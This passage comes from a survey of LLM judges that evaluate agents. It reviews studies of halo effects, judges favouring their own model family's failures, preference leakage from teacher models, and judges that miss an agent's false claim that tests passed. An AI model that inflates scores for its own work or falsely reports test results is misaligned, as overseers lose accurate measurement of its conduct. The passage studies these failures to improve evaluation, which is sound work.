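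A better judge wouldn't have solved the problem. When Rodrigues counted every mention of a wrong value, as the original judge had, the three newer judges also showed a rise of 20.0 points, compared with 26.5 originally. The result was misleading because the judge was asked whether the text contradicted a fact, while the study was meant to measure whether the agent had made a false claim. People answering the same question would also have flagged the planner's warning, so their labels wouldn't have exposed the problem.

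The error also penalises agents for reporting other agents' mistakes. Suppose a second agent reviews the payment repair and writes, "The first agent says the full test suite passes, but the log contains no such run." A judge that flags every false claim in a text would lower the reviewer's score for this sentence, so a reviewer that said nothing would score higher. To catch this fault before anyone uses the score, a developer could apply Chen and colleagues' test by adding an accurate report of another agent's mistake to a correct output and checking that the hallucination score stays the same.

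The re-scoring has its own weaknesses. No person has yet checked the new labels, only ten of the main runs had shared outputs, and the agents' instructions told them to point out discrepancies. In 40 later runs per condition, sharing outputs lowered the rate of agents' own false statements by 5.1 points when two Claude judges had to agree, but raised it by 1.6 points when one judge's label was enough. Among agents built on Llama, the booking agent's teammates adopted the wrong destination in 2 of 40 outputs. Some errors may therefore spread, but these results don't support an effect as large as the original one.

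### Why correlated scores don't prove halo

A score may also reflect more than the quality it names because of the halo effect, in which a rater's general impression influences separate scores. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* cites research on human raters that goes back to the psychologist Edward Thorndike, who documented the effect in 1920.

Suppose a judge's scores for efficiency and honest reporting have a correlation of 0.7 across 100 runs. The judge's general impression of each run may be influencing both scores. But an agent that keeps good notes may also avoid opening the same file twice and remember which tests it ran when it writes its report. In that case the two qualities occur together, and an accurate judge's scores should be correlated.

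*LLM Judges as Raters* reports that the judges' scores for different qualities of the Portuguese essays correlated with each other at 0.48 to 0.79 on average, depending on the judge. For the trained people who scored the English essays, the correlations were 0.54 to 0.74. Students who argue well often write well too, so these figures can't show how much of the correlation is halo.

To estimate halo, the audit first uses a statistical model to predict each score from the essay's overall quality, the judge's severity and the difficulty of the dimension. It then calculates

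residual = actual score − predicted score

and measures how far the residuals on different dimensions rise and fall together. Suppose the model predicts a 3 for both efficiency and honesty on two agent runs. If the judge gives the first run 4 and 4 and the second 2 and 2, the residuals are +1 and +1, then −1 and −1. They move together, which suggests halo. If the judge gives 4 and 2, then 2 and 4, they move in opposite directions.

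This method removes the effect of overall quality, but some real connections between dimensions may remain. For example, if note-taking makes agents both more efficient and more honest without helping them complete more tasks, the efficiency and honesty residuals will be correlated even if the judge scores every dimension correctly.

An experiment can separate the two explanations more directly. A developer can change one quality in a record and see whether the scores for the others move. For the payment run, the expected changes would be:

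| Edit to the record | Task completion | Efficiency | Honest reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove eleven of the twelve visits to the configuration file | Same | Higher | Same |
| Replace the false sentence with "I ran only the payment test" | Same | Same | Higher |
| Put the final report in a more formal style | Same | Same | Same |

If the honesty score rises after the first edit, the agent's actual abilities can't explain the increase, because its honesty hasn't changed. The developer should score each version several times to avoid mistaking random variation for an effect.

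### Halo in the essay audit

The audit first compared judges on the Portuguese essays with trained people on two sets of English essays. The judges' average residual correlation was 0.26. For the people, it was between 0.00 and 0.07 on one English set and 0.26 on the other. The judges' halo exceeded the pooled human figure by just enough to meet the criterion Sunkavalli had set in advance. But the two groups scored different essays, in different languages and with different rubrics.

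Sunkavalli therefore used another 7,700 calls to have the judges score the two English sets on the same qualities that people had scored, and analysed all the scores together.

| Residual correlation | Judges, lowest to highest | Median judge | The two human raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| English set 7 | 0.07 to 0.36 | 0.19 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| English set 8 | 0.27 to 0.58 | 0.37 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

No judge showed more halo than the more affected of the two people on either set, and the typical judge showed less than both. These results give no credible evidence that the judges have more halo than trained humans.

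Sunkavalli's results don't establish that the AI judges have less halo than people, either. The halo figures for people were 0.00 to 0.26 when the statistical model included only human scores, and 0.36 to 0.59 when it also included the judges' scores. The human scores were identical in both analyses, so halo figures from different studies aren't comparable unless the studies use the same raters and method. Sunkavalli also ran the second comparison only after seeing the first result, and considers the question open.

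Scoring each of the five qualities in a separate call had a clearer effect. When six of the cheaper judges did this in a further test on 125 Portuguese essays, the median residual correlation fell from 0.31 to 0.16, with a drop for five of the six judges. This test wasn't part of the original plan and covers only essays. A lower correlation also doesn't prove that the scores became more accurate, since adding random errors would lower it too. But Peng and colleagues found that judges of coding records were more accurate with one criterion per call, which is a second reason to pay for separate calls.

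A developer can't solve interference simply by adding dimensions to the rubric, and doing so can make it worse. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes research which found that each new dimension creates more ways for the scores to affect one another, and that listing the dimensions encourages a judge to ignore everything the list leaves out.

Halo can even make a rubric look better. Researchers sometimes treat a high Cronbach's alpha, a statistic that is high when the items in a test rise and fall together, as a sign of a capable judge. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) warns against this because errors that occur together can raise alpha. If an impressive final report makes a judge overrate efficiency, tool use and honesty at once, the three scores will all be too high but will agree with one another.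 The paper recommends using reference labels to measure how often the judge wrongly passes or fails each criterion, which also shows which criteria need rewriting.

### Eleven criteria in Rwanda

*Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* (Williams, Rutunda and colleagues, 2026) compared model judges with clinicians on each dimension separately. Five model judges and six clinicians rated answers to questions from community health workers in Rwanda, scoring each answer from 1 to 5 on 11 criteria. Some answers came from language models and others from local clinicians. The clinician raters were senior doctors with at least three years of clinical experience, according to *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*, the earlier study that recruited them.

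The researchers called a judge equivalent to the clinicians on a criterion if its expected score was almost certainly within 0.2 points of theirs. The best judge, Claude Opus 4.1, was equivalent on four of the 11 criteria. MedGemma was equivalent on three, GPT-5 on two, Gemini 2.5 Pro on one and GPT-OSS on none. A weighted combination of Claude, Gemini and MedGemma was equivalent on five. These counts may overstate the agreement, because a judge can match the clinicians' average score while disagreeing with them about individual answers.

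All five judges failed on the criterion of potential for demographic bias. They gave nearly every answer a perfect score. The clinicians saw bias in some answers, though they disagreed about which ones. The judges' scores resemble those of Chen and colleagues' judge that never changes its verdict. The judges did not fail this way on a related criterion, whether an answer showed an understanding of the local context, so a developer can't assume that success on one dimension carries over to a similar one.

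Four of the five judges were also too lenient about irrelevant content but showed no such pattern for important omissions. A broad dimension such as "completeness" would hide this difference. Claude, Gemini and GPT-OSS also favoured long answers much more than the clinicians did. A judge scoring an agent's report could similarly penalise it for leaving out a failed test but not for surrounding that result with ten paragraphs of routine detail.

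Agreement was much better in another medical evaluation, OpenAI's HealthBench, where GPT-4.1 matched human judges on all 34 criteria. HealthBench uses yes-or-no criteria written for each case, such as whether an answer gives the right dose, while the Rwandan study used general criteria on a five-point scale. This may explain much of the difference in agreement, but the studies also used different models, raters and questions. Williams and colleagues gave the AI judges only simple instructions, without Rwandan clinical guidelines or worked examples. Several of the models that Williams and colleagues tested have since been replaced, so the count of four no longer reflects what the best judges can do.

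### When a profile is more useful than a total

Developers need a separate score for each dimension, not just a total, to see which of the judge's ratings to distrust. In the Rwandan study, Claude's combined ratings across all criteria were close to the clinicians' but not close enough to count as equivalent. On individual criteria, Claude was sometimes too lenient and sometimes too harsh, and these errors partly cancelled out in the combined ratings.

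A profile of separate scores shows an engineer what to fix in an agent. The engineer can't tell from a low total for the payment run whether to improve the repair, stop the repeated file visits or correct the way the agent reports its tests. A good score on one dimension can also offset a false report in a weighted total, as in the earlier comparison of Agents A and B.

But the differences within a profile are less reliable than the scores themselves. When two dimensions have equally spread scores and independent random errors, test theory gives

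reliability of the difference = (average reliability of the two scores − their correlation) / (1 − their correlation)

Suppose efficiency and honesty scores each have a reliability of 0.85. If the correlation between them is 0.48, the lowest among the essay judges, the difference between them has a reliability of (0.85 − 0.48) / (1 − 0.48), or 0.71. If the correlation is 0.79, the highest, the reliability falls to 0.29, and most of the variation in the difference is random. At that reliability, a developer who reads "efficiency 4, honesty 3" for one run would learn very little from the gap. Averaging over many runs reduces the random error, but it doesn't remove halo.

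If the scores on every dimension always rise and fall together, reporting them separately adds no information to the total score. This can happen because the judge can't tell the dimensions apart, or because the agents really are either good at everything or bad at everything. In the second case the total is sufficient, at least until a new agent is good at one thing and bad at another.

A dimension that gets the same score on every run is also uninformative, and it can mislead readers. A row of perfect scores for demographic bias looks like evidence that the answers are fair, even if the judge can't detect bias. Developers can test a dimension by deliberately adding a relevant fault to the work. If the judge can't detect the fault, they should leave that dimension out of the judge's profile and have people check it instead.

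## How a judge's bias towards its own model family is measured

Suppose the model that powers the payment agent also judges its work, and gives the agent's repair 4 out of 5 and an unrelated model's repair 3. The agent's repair may be better, so these scores alone aren't evidence of self-preference. Any measure of self-preference has to separate favouritism from quality, and researchers have tried several ways to do this.

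Bias is easiest to separate from deserved preference on tasks such as mathematics and code, where a program can check the answers. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) used such tasks. Stronger models preferred their own answers more, but much of that preference was deserved because their answers were better. The study calls a preference harmful only when the judge chooses its own answer even though that answer is wrong. This was a particular problem on questions that the judge itself answered badly.

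### How often a judge passes its own failures

Pombal and colleagues apply the same idea to yes-or-no criteria. They take only the criteria that a model's output failed according to the reference labels, and count how many of them the judge wrongly marks as met. A lenient judge will wrongly pass many failures by any model, so they divide one rate by another:

self-preference ratio = share of its own failures that the judge passes / average share of unrelated models' failures that it passes

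A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. The ratio for family bias replaces the judge's own failures in the numerator with those of other models in its family. The denominator always excludes those models, because including them would make a judge that favours them look fairer than it is.

A ratio of two pass rates is hard to interpret without the rates themselves. A judge that passes 12% of its own failures and 8% of unrelated models' failures has a ratio of 1.5. Another judge that passes 2% and 0.1% has a ratio of 20, even though it wrongly passes a smaller share of its own failures and the gap between its two rates is 1.9 percentage points instead of 4.

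### Results on instructions and code

Twelve models produced the outputs and judged them. One test used IFEval, a set of 541 prompts with instructions that a program can check, such as writing without commas. Eleven of the twelve judges had a ratio above 1, but the result was statistically clear for only two. There is little data on strong models because they rarely fail. GPT-5 failed 32 of the IFEval criteria and wrongly passed 7 of those failures, so its ratio of 1.47 has a wide 95% interval, from 0.48 to 2.53.

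The results were clearer on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. The judge read a program and decided whether it would pass each of the problem's tests. The reference labels came from running those tests.

| Judge | Own failures passed | Unrelated models' failures passed | Ratio | Accuracy on all verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 38.0% | 1.9% | 20.15 | 97% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38.0% | 22.3% | 1.71 | 92% |
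| Llama 4 Scout | 79.2% | 67.8% | 1.17 | 77% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 6.3% | 7.6% | 0.83 | 65% |

GPT-5's ratio of 20.15 also reflects a large absolute gap, since it passed 38% of its own failures and only 1.9% of the other models' failures. Its overall accuracy of 97% doesn't show this, because only about 0.5% of its verdicts were on its own failures. A developer who checks a judge's accuracy on a mixture of models could easily miss this bias.

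The ratio doesn't show how wrong a score is, either. GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 passed the same share of their own failures, and GPT-5's ratio is much higher only because it judged other models' code better. GPT-5's code failed about 6% of the tests, so its wrong passes added only about 2 percentage points to its own pass rate. Llama 4 Scout's ratio was close to 1, but its wrong passes added about 40 points to its own pass rate. Qwen 3 235B had a ratio below 1 and few wrong passes, but it was a poor judge because it rejected a lot of working code.

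Using another model from the same family as the judge doesn't solve the problem. GPT-5's ratio for GPT-oss-120B was 11.91. GPT-oss-120B's ratio for GPT-5 was 8.95, higher than its ratio of 5.97 for its own code.

Part of GPT-5's high ratio may come from the kind of mistakes it makes. Models that are better at programming make subtler mistakes, and Pombal and colleagues confirmed that the stronger models' failures were harder to judge. To account for this, they grouped the programs by how often all twelve judges were right about them. In three of the four groups they report, GPT-5's ratio was between 7 and 15. In the group that was easiest to judge, GPT-5 passed none of its own failed programs.

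### Results on medical answers

No program can check most of the criteria in HealthBench, such as whether an answer communicates clearly, so Pombal and colleagues used the majority vote of five judges, one from each model family, as the reference label. A ratio above 1 means that a judge was more lenient on its own answers than on those of other models, and GPT-5's ratio was 1.54. Several judges were harder on their own answers, including Llama 4 Maverick (0.71), Llama 4 Scout (0.80) and Claude Haiku 4.5 (0.90).

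The reference vote included GPT-oss-120B, which could hide some of the GPT models' bias. When the researchers removed each judge's family from the vote, GPT-5's ratio rose to 1.67 and GPT-oss-120B's rose from 1.00 to 1.26. The other judges' ratios barely changed.

Pombal and colleagues also calculated how much this bias changed the benchmark's final scores, after subtracting each judge's general severity. Gemma 3 4B scored itself 10.9 points too high out of 100, and GPT-5 scored itself 4.6 points too high. A few points can decide the order of leading models. Five of the twelve judges gave themselves slightly lower scores than their severity alone would predict, though Pombal and colleagues see a clear pattern of judges favouring themselves.

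Gemma 3 4B raised the scores of the two stronger models in its own family by 8.5 and 5.8 points, but those of the two Llama models, which are weaker than it, by less than 2. This fits family bias better than a tendency to overrate weak answers, which was another possible explanation because Gemma 3 4B was the least accurate of the judges on HealthBench.

The score and the ratio can also give conflicting results. Llama 4 Scout's ratio was 0.80, but it still gave itself 2.6 points too many. The ratio counts only wrong passes, while the score also depends on wrong failures and the weight of each criterion.

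The bias also varied by topic. Having written an answer raised a judge's odds of overrating it about twice as much in conversations about emergency referrals as in conversations without a topic label.

### Comparison formats and panels

Self-preference was considerably stronger when the judge chose between two answers than when it scored them separately. Yes-or-no criteria were about as vulnerable as numeric scores. Asking about each criterion in a separate call produced slightly more bias than asking about all of them together, although separate calls have improved accuracy and reduced halo in other tests.

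Pombal and colleagues then replaced the single judge with a majority vote of five judges from different families. On LiveCodeBench, the ratio fell from 20.15 to 4.18 for GPT-5's code and from 1.78 to 1.29 for Claude Sonnet 4.5's. On IFEval, none of the changes was large enough to rule out chance.

Shared errors explain part of what remains. On some tests every model's program failed, so any "pass" was a mistake. The judges still agreed on these tests more than chance would predict. GPT-5's failures also seem to have been hard for the other judges to see, given the remaining ratio of 4.18. GPT-5 had only one vote in five, so at least two other judges had to make the same mistake for the panel to wrongly pass its code.

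### Comparing the judge's scores with human scores

In *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025), nine models answered 596 prompts, most of them chat questions and news articles to summarise, and then judged the 5,364 answers. To account for differences in quality, three trained people also scored each answer on completeness, conciseness, logical robustness, logical correctness, helpfulness and faithfulness to the source.

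The study uses regression, which estimates how much each of several factors contributes to a score:

judge's score = severity + sensitivity × human score + own-work bonus + family bonus + dimension effect + error

Sensitivity measures how strongly the judge's scores follow the human scores. The own-work bonus applies only when the judge scores its own answer, and the family bonus applies only when it scores an answer from another model in its family. The dimension effect accounts for judges scoring some qualities, such as conciseness, more generously than people do.

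The study illustrates this with a judge that scores answers from 0 to 1 and has a sensitivity of 0.8, an own-work bonus of 0.25 and all other terms at zero. If people rate an answer at 0.5, the judge gives it 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 when another model wrote it and 0.40 + 0.25 = 0.65 when the judge wrote it. The judge's average scores can hide this bonus. If people rate its own answers at 0.3 on average and other models' answers at 0.6, the judge gives them 0.49 and 0.48, so it appears to treat both equally even though its own answers are only half as good.

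GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet clearly scored their own work too high, while Llama 3 8B scored its own too low. The GPT and Claude models also favoured other models from their own families, but the Llama and Mistral models did not. The biases were small, but most average scores lay between 0.90 and 1.0, so they could still change the ranking. For example, the average scores of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet differed by about 0.02, which is roughly the size of the bias.

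Separate regressions for each dimension showed that the GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured themselves most on logical correctness, while Mistral Large did so on faithfulness. Llama 3 8B also scored itself too harshly mainly on faithfulness, where people saw little difference between the models. A judge of agents might likewise score its own model fairly on efficiency but too generously on honest reporting.

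The method depends on reliable human scores. The three raters gave identical scores 81% of the time, but their agreement beyond chance was only 0.28. Random errors in the human scores make the regression undercorrect for quality, so some of a strong model's deserved advantage looks like bias. When Spiliopoulou and colleagues removed the two weakest models, the estimated bonuses shrank slightly. Replacing the human scores with scores from models outside the judge's family did not change the main pattern.

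The study also uses a 10% significance level, so if none of the nine judges were biased, about one would still appear biased by chance. Its models date from 2023 and 2024.

### Comparing answers of equal quality

In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) used models instead of people to score answers. Twenty models answered 100 everyday questions, such as how to clean a showerhead. Two other models, GPT-5-Chat-Latest and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored every answer from 0 to 10. If two answers to the same question scored within 0.25 points of each other, the researchers treated them as equally good.

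Each of the twenty models then chose between its own answer and an equally good one, once in each order. The study counts a choice only if the judge picks its own answer both times. For the baseline, the judge compares two other models' answers of the same quality, and the researchers name one of them as the target in advance:

self-preference = rate of choosing its own answer − rate of choosing the target answer

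LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer 74.1% of the time and the target answer 43.4% of the time, so its self-preference was 30.7 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was at the other extreme, choosing its own answer 19.3% of the time and the target answer 42.2% of the time, a self-preference of −22.9 points. Eight models favoured themselves, nine favoured others and three were close to neutral.

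More capable models weren't less biased. Thirteen of the models could pick the clearly better of two answers at least 80% of the time. Of those, six favoured themselves by more than 8 points, four favoured others by more than 8 points, and three were in between. LongCat-Flash-Chat scored highest on this test, at 87%, and had the strongest self-preference, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 84% and had the strongest preference for others. The quality of a model's own answers didn't predict its bias either. Yang and colleagues write in their introduction that stronger models often have more self-preference, but their results show no clear trend in either direction.

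The baseline includes each pair with either answer as the target, so it should come to about half the share of pairs on which the judge gives the same verdict in both orders. This corrects for judges whose verdicts depend on the order of the answers. It doesn't remove preferences for a certain style, although Yang and colleagues claim that it does. If a judge favors numbered lists and also writes them, it will choose its own list over an equally good paragraph, but it would choose any other model's list as well. The method would count this as self-preference, even though the judge's choice doesn't depend on who wrote the answer.

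Either way, the judge's own model gets an undeserved advantage when a developer compares agents, but the remedies would differ. An instruction to ignore formatting might correct a preference for lists, but it would do little against a preference for the judge's own work.

The labels of equal quality are also uncertain. When three experts grouped a deliberately difficult sample of answers by quality, their groups matched the automatic labels for 79.8% of pairs. Yang and colleagues say they excluded the scoring models' families from the test, but two of the twenty tested models were Gemma 3 models from Google, which also makes Gemini, one of the scoring models. If Gemini overrated the Gemma answers, they would have been paired with answers that were actually better, and Gemma's measured self-preference would be too low. Yang and colleagues also acknowledge that their study doesn't separate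 self-preference from family bias.

### When the judge can't solve the question

*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, ICML 2026) argues that much of the reported self-preference isn't favouritism, because a judge usually can't recognise a wrong answer to a question it got wrong itself.

Suppose a model fails to detect that three shares of a €9.00 refund already add up exactly. As an agent, it adds an unnecessary cent to correct the total, and as a judge, it accepts that correction. If researchers test the judge only on its own correction, it seems to favour itself. But it would accept the same mistake from any other agent, because it can't detect the mistake.

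Roytburg and colleagues test for this by replacing the judge's answer. They take a question that the judge got wrong and a reference model got right, show the judge both answers, and record the probability that it chooses its own. Then they replace its answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and ask again:

self-preference = probability of choosing its own wrong answer − probability of choosing another model's wrong answer

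A judge that guesses will choose its own wrong answer half the time. Earlier studies would have counted all of these choices as harmful self-preference. With the new control, the measured self-preference is zero, because the judge chooses other models' wrong answers just as often.

The researchers repeated the experiments of four earlier studies with this control, using 16 models, nine datasets and 37,448 queries. They included the mathematics, code and multiple-choice tests from *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* These are some of the results on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions:

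| Judge | Chose its own wrong answer | Difference from another model's wrong answer, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 53.9% | +2.8 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 62.0% | +19.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 18.7% | −12.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35.5% | +0.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.4% | +23.3 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 43.2% | +0.9 |

Only 51% of the earlier findings remained statistically significant. On competition mathematics, 2 of 11 judges still favoured themselves, compared with 7 of 11 on the exam questions and 7 of 11 on code. All six results for translation and truthfulness remained significant but became much smaller.

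The news summaries gave the opposite result. Panickssery and colleagues' 2024 experiments had linked self-preference to a model's ability to recognise its own writing. When the experiments were repeated, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo chose a worse summary 18 to 23 points less often when it was their own than when it was another model's.

### How much of the bias is left

*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* gives conflicting descriptions of its best-known figure, 89.6%, which makes the figure hard to interpret. The main text attributes an average of 89.6% of measured self-preference to the judge's uncertainty. The conference abstract uses the same number for the findings that remain significant. The lay summary beside the abstract reports that the sign of real self-preference was missing in 89.6% of reported instances.

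Even the first reading makes the remaining bias sound smaller than it is. It counts every wrong vote for the judge's own answer as self-preference, so a judge that guesses starts with a "bias" of 50%, and removing that "bias" counts as a 100% reduction. Qwen2.5 72B's figure on the exam questions fell by 69%, from 62.0% to 19.3 points, but it still chose its own mistakes 19 points more often than other models' mistakes, which is a serious bias.

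The control also changes which models look risky. Without it, Qwen2.5 3B and Qwen2.5 72B differed by only 8 points on the exam questions. With it, the bias rose with every increase in size among the five Qwen models, from 2.8 points at 3 billion parameters, through 10.3, 12.9 and 17.1, to 19.3 at 72 billion. On code the pattern was irregular, and the 32-billion model's bias was only 0.5 points. Yang and colleagues found no trend across models from different developers, so size may affect bias within a family without predicting which developer's model is fairer. Neither study supports choosing the strongest available judge in the hope that it will be impartial.

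The larger models' results may still partly reflect a difference in answer quality. Two answers can both be wrong while one is much more convincing. If Qwen2.5 72B makes subtle mistakes and the replacement answers contain obvious ones, it will choose its own more often without favouring itself. Roytburg and colleagues found that the judges and the models that supplied the replacements had similar success rates overall, which makes a large difference in quality less likely but doesn't show that the individual answers were equally convincing. Some samples are also small, with only 20 questions for Qwen2.5 72B in mathematics and 50 on the exam.

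The control could also hide family bias. If the replacement answer comes from another model in the judge's family, and the judge favours that model, the baseline rises and the measured self-preference falls. A test of family bias would need wrong answers to the same question from the judge, another model in its family and an unrelated model.

Results differ on whether reasoning before the verdict reduces self-preference. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* reports that it reduced harmful self-preference. With the new control, Roytburg and colleagues found mixed results, and the Qwen models favoured themselves more. Yang and colleagues also found slight increases in some cases. Reasoning may make a judge more accurate without reducing its bias. When Pombal and colleagues raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's reasoning effort from the default to high on IFEval, its accuracy rose from 84%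 to 92%, but its ratio also rose, from 0.98 to 1.63.

Yang and colleagues had more success with a different instruction. The judge chose the better answer separately for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and the majority of the five choices was its verdict. This reduced the average bias of four strongly biased models by 31.5%, though more than half of the improvement came from one of the four, LongCat-Flash-Chat.

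### Whether the other studies meet the objection

A study can meet Roytburg and colleagues' objection by comparing how the judge evaluates its own answers with how it evaluates equally bad answers to the same question from other models.

| Study | Comparison for the judge's own work | Same question? | What could still look like self-preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spiliopoulou and colleagues | Answers with similar human scores | Not necessarily | Questions the judge can't answer, errors in the human scores |
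| Yang and colleagues | Answers with similar model scores | Yes | A preference for the judge's own style |
| Pombal and colleagues, main ratio | Unrelated models' failures | Not necessarily | Failures that are harder to see |
| Pombal and colleagues, matched test of GPT-5 | Another model's failure on the same criterion | Yes | Subtler mistakes by GPT-5 |
| Roytburg and colleagues | Another model's wrong answer | Yes | More convincing mistakes by the judge |

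Spiliopoulou and colleagues don't answer the objection. Their regression compares answers that people scored alike, but a judge's own bad answers will often be to questions it doesn't understand, while other models' bad answers may be to questions it does understand. The judge could then miss its own mistakes and catch the other models' mistakes without any favouritism. Yang and colleagues largely answer the objection, because a judge that guesses would choose its own answer and the target answer equally often, though style remains a problem for their method.

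The matched test by Pombal and colleagues is the best evidence that a recent model is still biased towards its own output. They compared GPT-5's judgments only on criteria that both GPT-5 and another model had failed. On LiveCodeBench, GPT-5 was 5.45 times as likely to mark its own failure as a pass as it was Claude Sonnet 4.5's, and 12.33 times as likely as it was Qwen 3 235B's. These ratios come from 209 and 247 shared failures, and their intervals are wide, with lower ends of 3.07 and 6.45. On HealthBench the ratios were 1.46 and 1.44. They report this test only for GPT-5, so the other judges' ratios have weaker support.

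A judge may pass more of one agent's failures because that agent's mistakes are subtler, and a second judge from an unrelated model family could help separate this effect from bias. Suppose a developer finds criteria that both Agent A and Agent B failed. Judge A, built on the same model as Agent A, passes 30% of Agent A's failures and 15% of Agent B's, a gap of 15 points. A judge from a third family passes 20% and 15%. Its gap of 5 points suggests that Agent A's mistakes are somewhat harder to see. Subtracting 5 from 15 leaves 10 points as a better estimate of Judge A's bias. This assumes that subtle mistakes mislead both judges to the same extent.

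If a judge passes 38% of its own model's failures, that model's score is too high whether the cause is favouritism or inability. The cause matters more for choosing a remedy. If the judge can't solve the task, a reference solution or a test may correct the error. If it favours its own model's work even when it could detect the mistake, a judge from another family is more promising.

All these measurements come from chat answers, summaries, exam questions and short programs. An agent's record contains more evidence, such as failed tests, that could help a judge catch mistakes it would otherwise miss. It also contains many more of the agent's own words, which could strengthen the judge's preference for a familiar style. In *AgentRewardBench*, the GPT-4o judge overrated the unrelated Qwen agent more than the agent built on GPT-4o. This shows that a shared model isn't always the largest source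 of error, but the judge may still have favored its own model, because the Qwen agent's failures may have been harder to detect.

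## How shared training and design lead a judge and an agent to agree

An agent that shares training or design with its judge can score higher because its writing style is familiar to the judge, because it was trained on the judge's outputs or verdicts, or because the two share mistakes or a character.

### Familiar wording

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery et al., 2024) and a later forum post, *Manipulating Self Preference in LLMs*, describe judges that prefer their own writing more strongly when they are better at recognizing it.

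A reader commenting on a forum post about the 2024 study suggested a simpler explanation. To check an answer, a judge in effect answers the question itself and compares the two answers. Two copies of one model agree more often than two different models do, so a judge gives higher scores to a copy of itself, even if it can't tell which model wrote the answer.

In 2024, Wataoka and colleagues proposed that judges give higher scores to text that is more predictable to them, whoever wrote it. A model's own text is predictable to it because the model tends to pick words to which it assigns a high probability. Closely related models write similar text, so this would explain why judges favor text from their own model family as well as their own text.

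Style also seems to affect scores for code. *The effort halo*, from the software vendor Faros AI, reports that each combination of a model and the software that runs it as an agent leaves recognisable patterns in its code, and that these patterns raise or lower a judge's scores by a stable amount. Adding comments, logging or persuasive language didn't raise the scores. Faros AI now treats small differences as ties and adjusts close comparisons using tasks that a program can check. The company was testing its own methods, so the results need independent confirmation, but writing code is much closer to an agent's work than writing summaries is.

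### Training on the judge's outputs

Developers often train a model on text that a stronger model wrote. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the stronger model, the teacher, favours its student when it judges answers. Three teachers, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, each answered the same 30,000 prompts. The researchers trained separate copies of two small models, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 14B, on each teacher's answers. Students of different teachers then answered the same chat questions, and the teachers judged which answers were better.

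The study's measure compares a student's win rate under its own teacher with its win rate under the other student's teacher:

excess = (own teacher's win rate − average of the two win rates) / average of the two win rates

The preference leakage score is the mean of the two students' excesses. A student's excess is the amount by which its win rate under its own teacher exceeds its average across both judges, divided by that average. Suppose GPT-4o's student wins 60% of comparisons when GPT-4o judges and 40% when Gemini judges. Its average is 50%, so its excess is 10/50, or 20%. If there are no ties, Gemini's student also wins 60% under its own teacher and 40% under the other, so the score is 20%. When the students are evenly matched, as here, the score equals the difference in percentage points between a student's win rates under the two judges.

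| Teachers | Mistral 7B students | Qwen2.5 14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |

Li and colleagues conclude that the bias is widespread, but every large score involves Gemini. The same pattern would appear if only Gemini favoured its students, or if GPT-4o and Llama had preferences too similar for either to favour its own student over the other's. The score can't distinguish these cases because it includes no human verdicts.

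The researchers then used the Mistral models trained on data from GPT-4o and Gemini to vary how closely the judge was related to the model that wrote the training data.

| Relation of the data's author to the judge | Score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Student of the judge, same prompts | 19.3% |
| Student of the judge, different prompts | 22.3% |
| Same family and series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

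In the second and third rows, a Mistral model that had learned from a teacher wrote new answers, and a fresh Mistral model learned from those. Nearly all the bias remained after this extra generation. A developer who trains an agent on outputs from a small open model may therefore unknowingly give it a larger model's preferences. The low score in the last row is harder to interpret because the judges, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro, are weaker as well as more distantly related, and noisy verdicts would also lower the score.

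Mixing in other training data reduced the bias in proportion to the amount added, but there was no threshold at which the bias disappeared. The smallest student models had the highest scores. Bias was lowest on questions with a definite answer, such as mathematics, and higher on writing and programming.

The judges could not recognise their students' work. They were right 41 to 53% of the time when they saw one answer and 30 to 52% when they saw two, no better than guessing. A small program that the researchers trained to identify which of three students had written an answer was right 82.4% of the time. The answers therefore had distinctive features, and the judges apparently responded to these features without being able to identify the student.

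To find out which features mattered, Li and colleagues had another model rewrite the answers without changing their meaning. Removing the original style lowered the score for GPT and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%, removing the formatting lowered it to 9.8%, and changing the wording lowered it to 11.2%. For Llama and Gemini, the reductions were smaller, and changing the wording made almost no difference. These results support familiarity over recognition as an explanation, but they also show that style isn't the whole explanation.

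Paraphrasing didn't help in another test, where people had labelled the better answer. GPT-4 wrongly chose answers from related student models, such as Vicuna, more often than it wrongly rejected them. The gap was 17.8 points before paraphrasing and 18.7 after. Telling the judge about the problem didn't help either, but adjusting its verdicts with a separate set of examples reduced the gap to 7.3 points.

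On a public leaderboard with GPT-4 Preview as the judge, three Vicuna models ranked an average of 1.33 places higher than in human votes. Three models are too few to establish the size of the effect. The experiments also used small models' chat answers rather than agents' records. An agent's record contains tool results that no teacher wrote, which may weaken the effect, but the agent's messages and final report would still carry the teacher's style.

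### Shared mistakes

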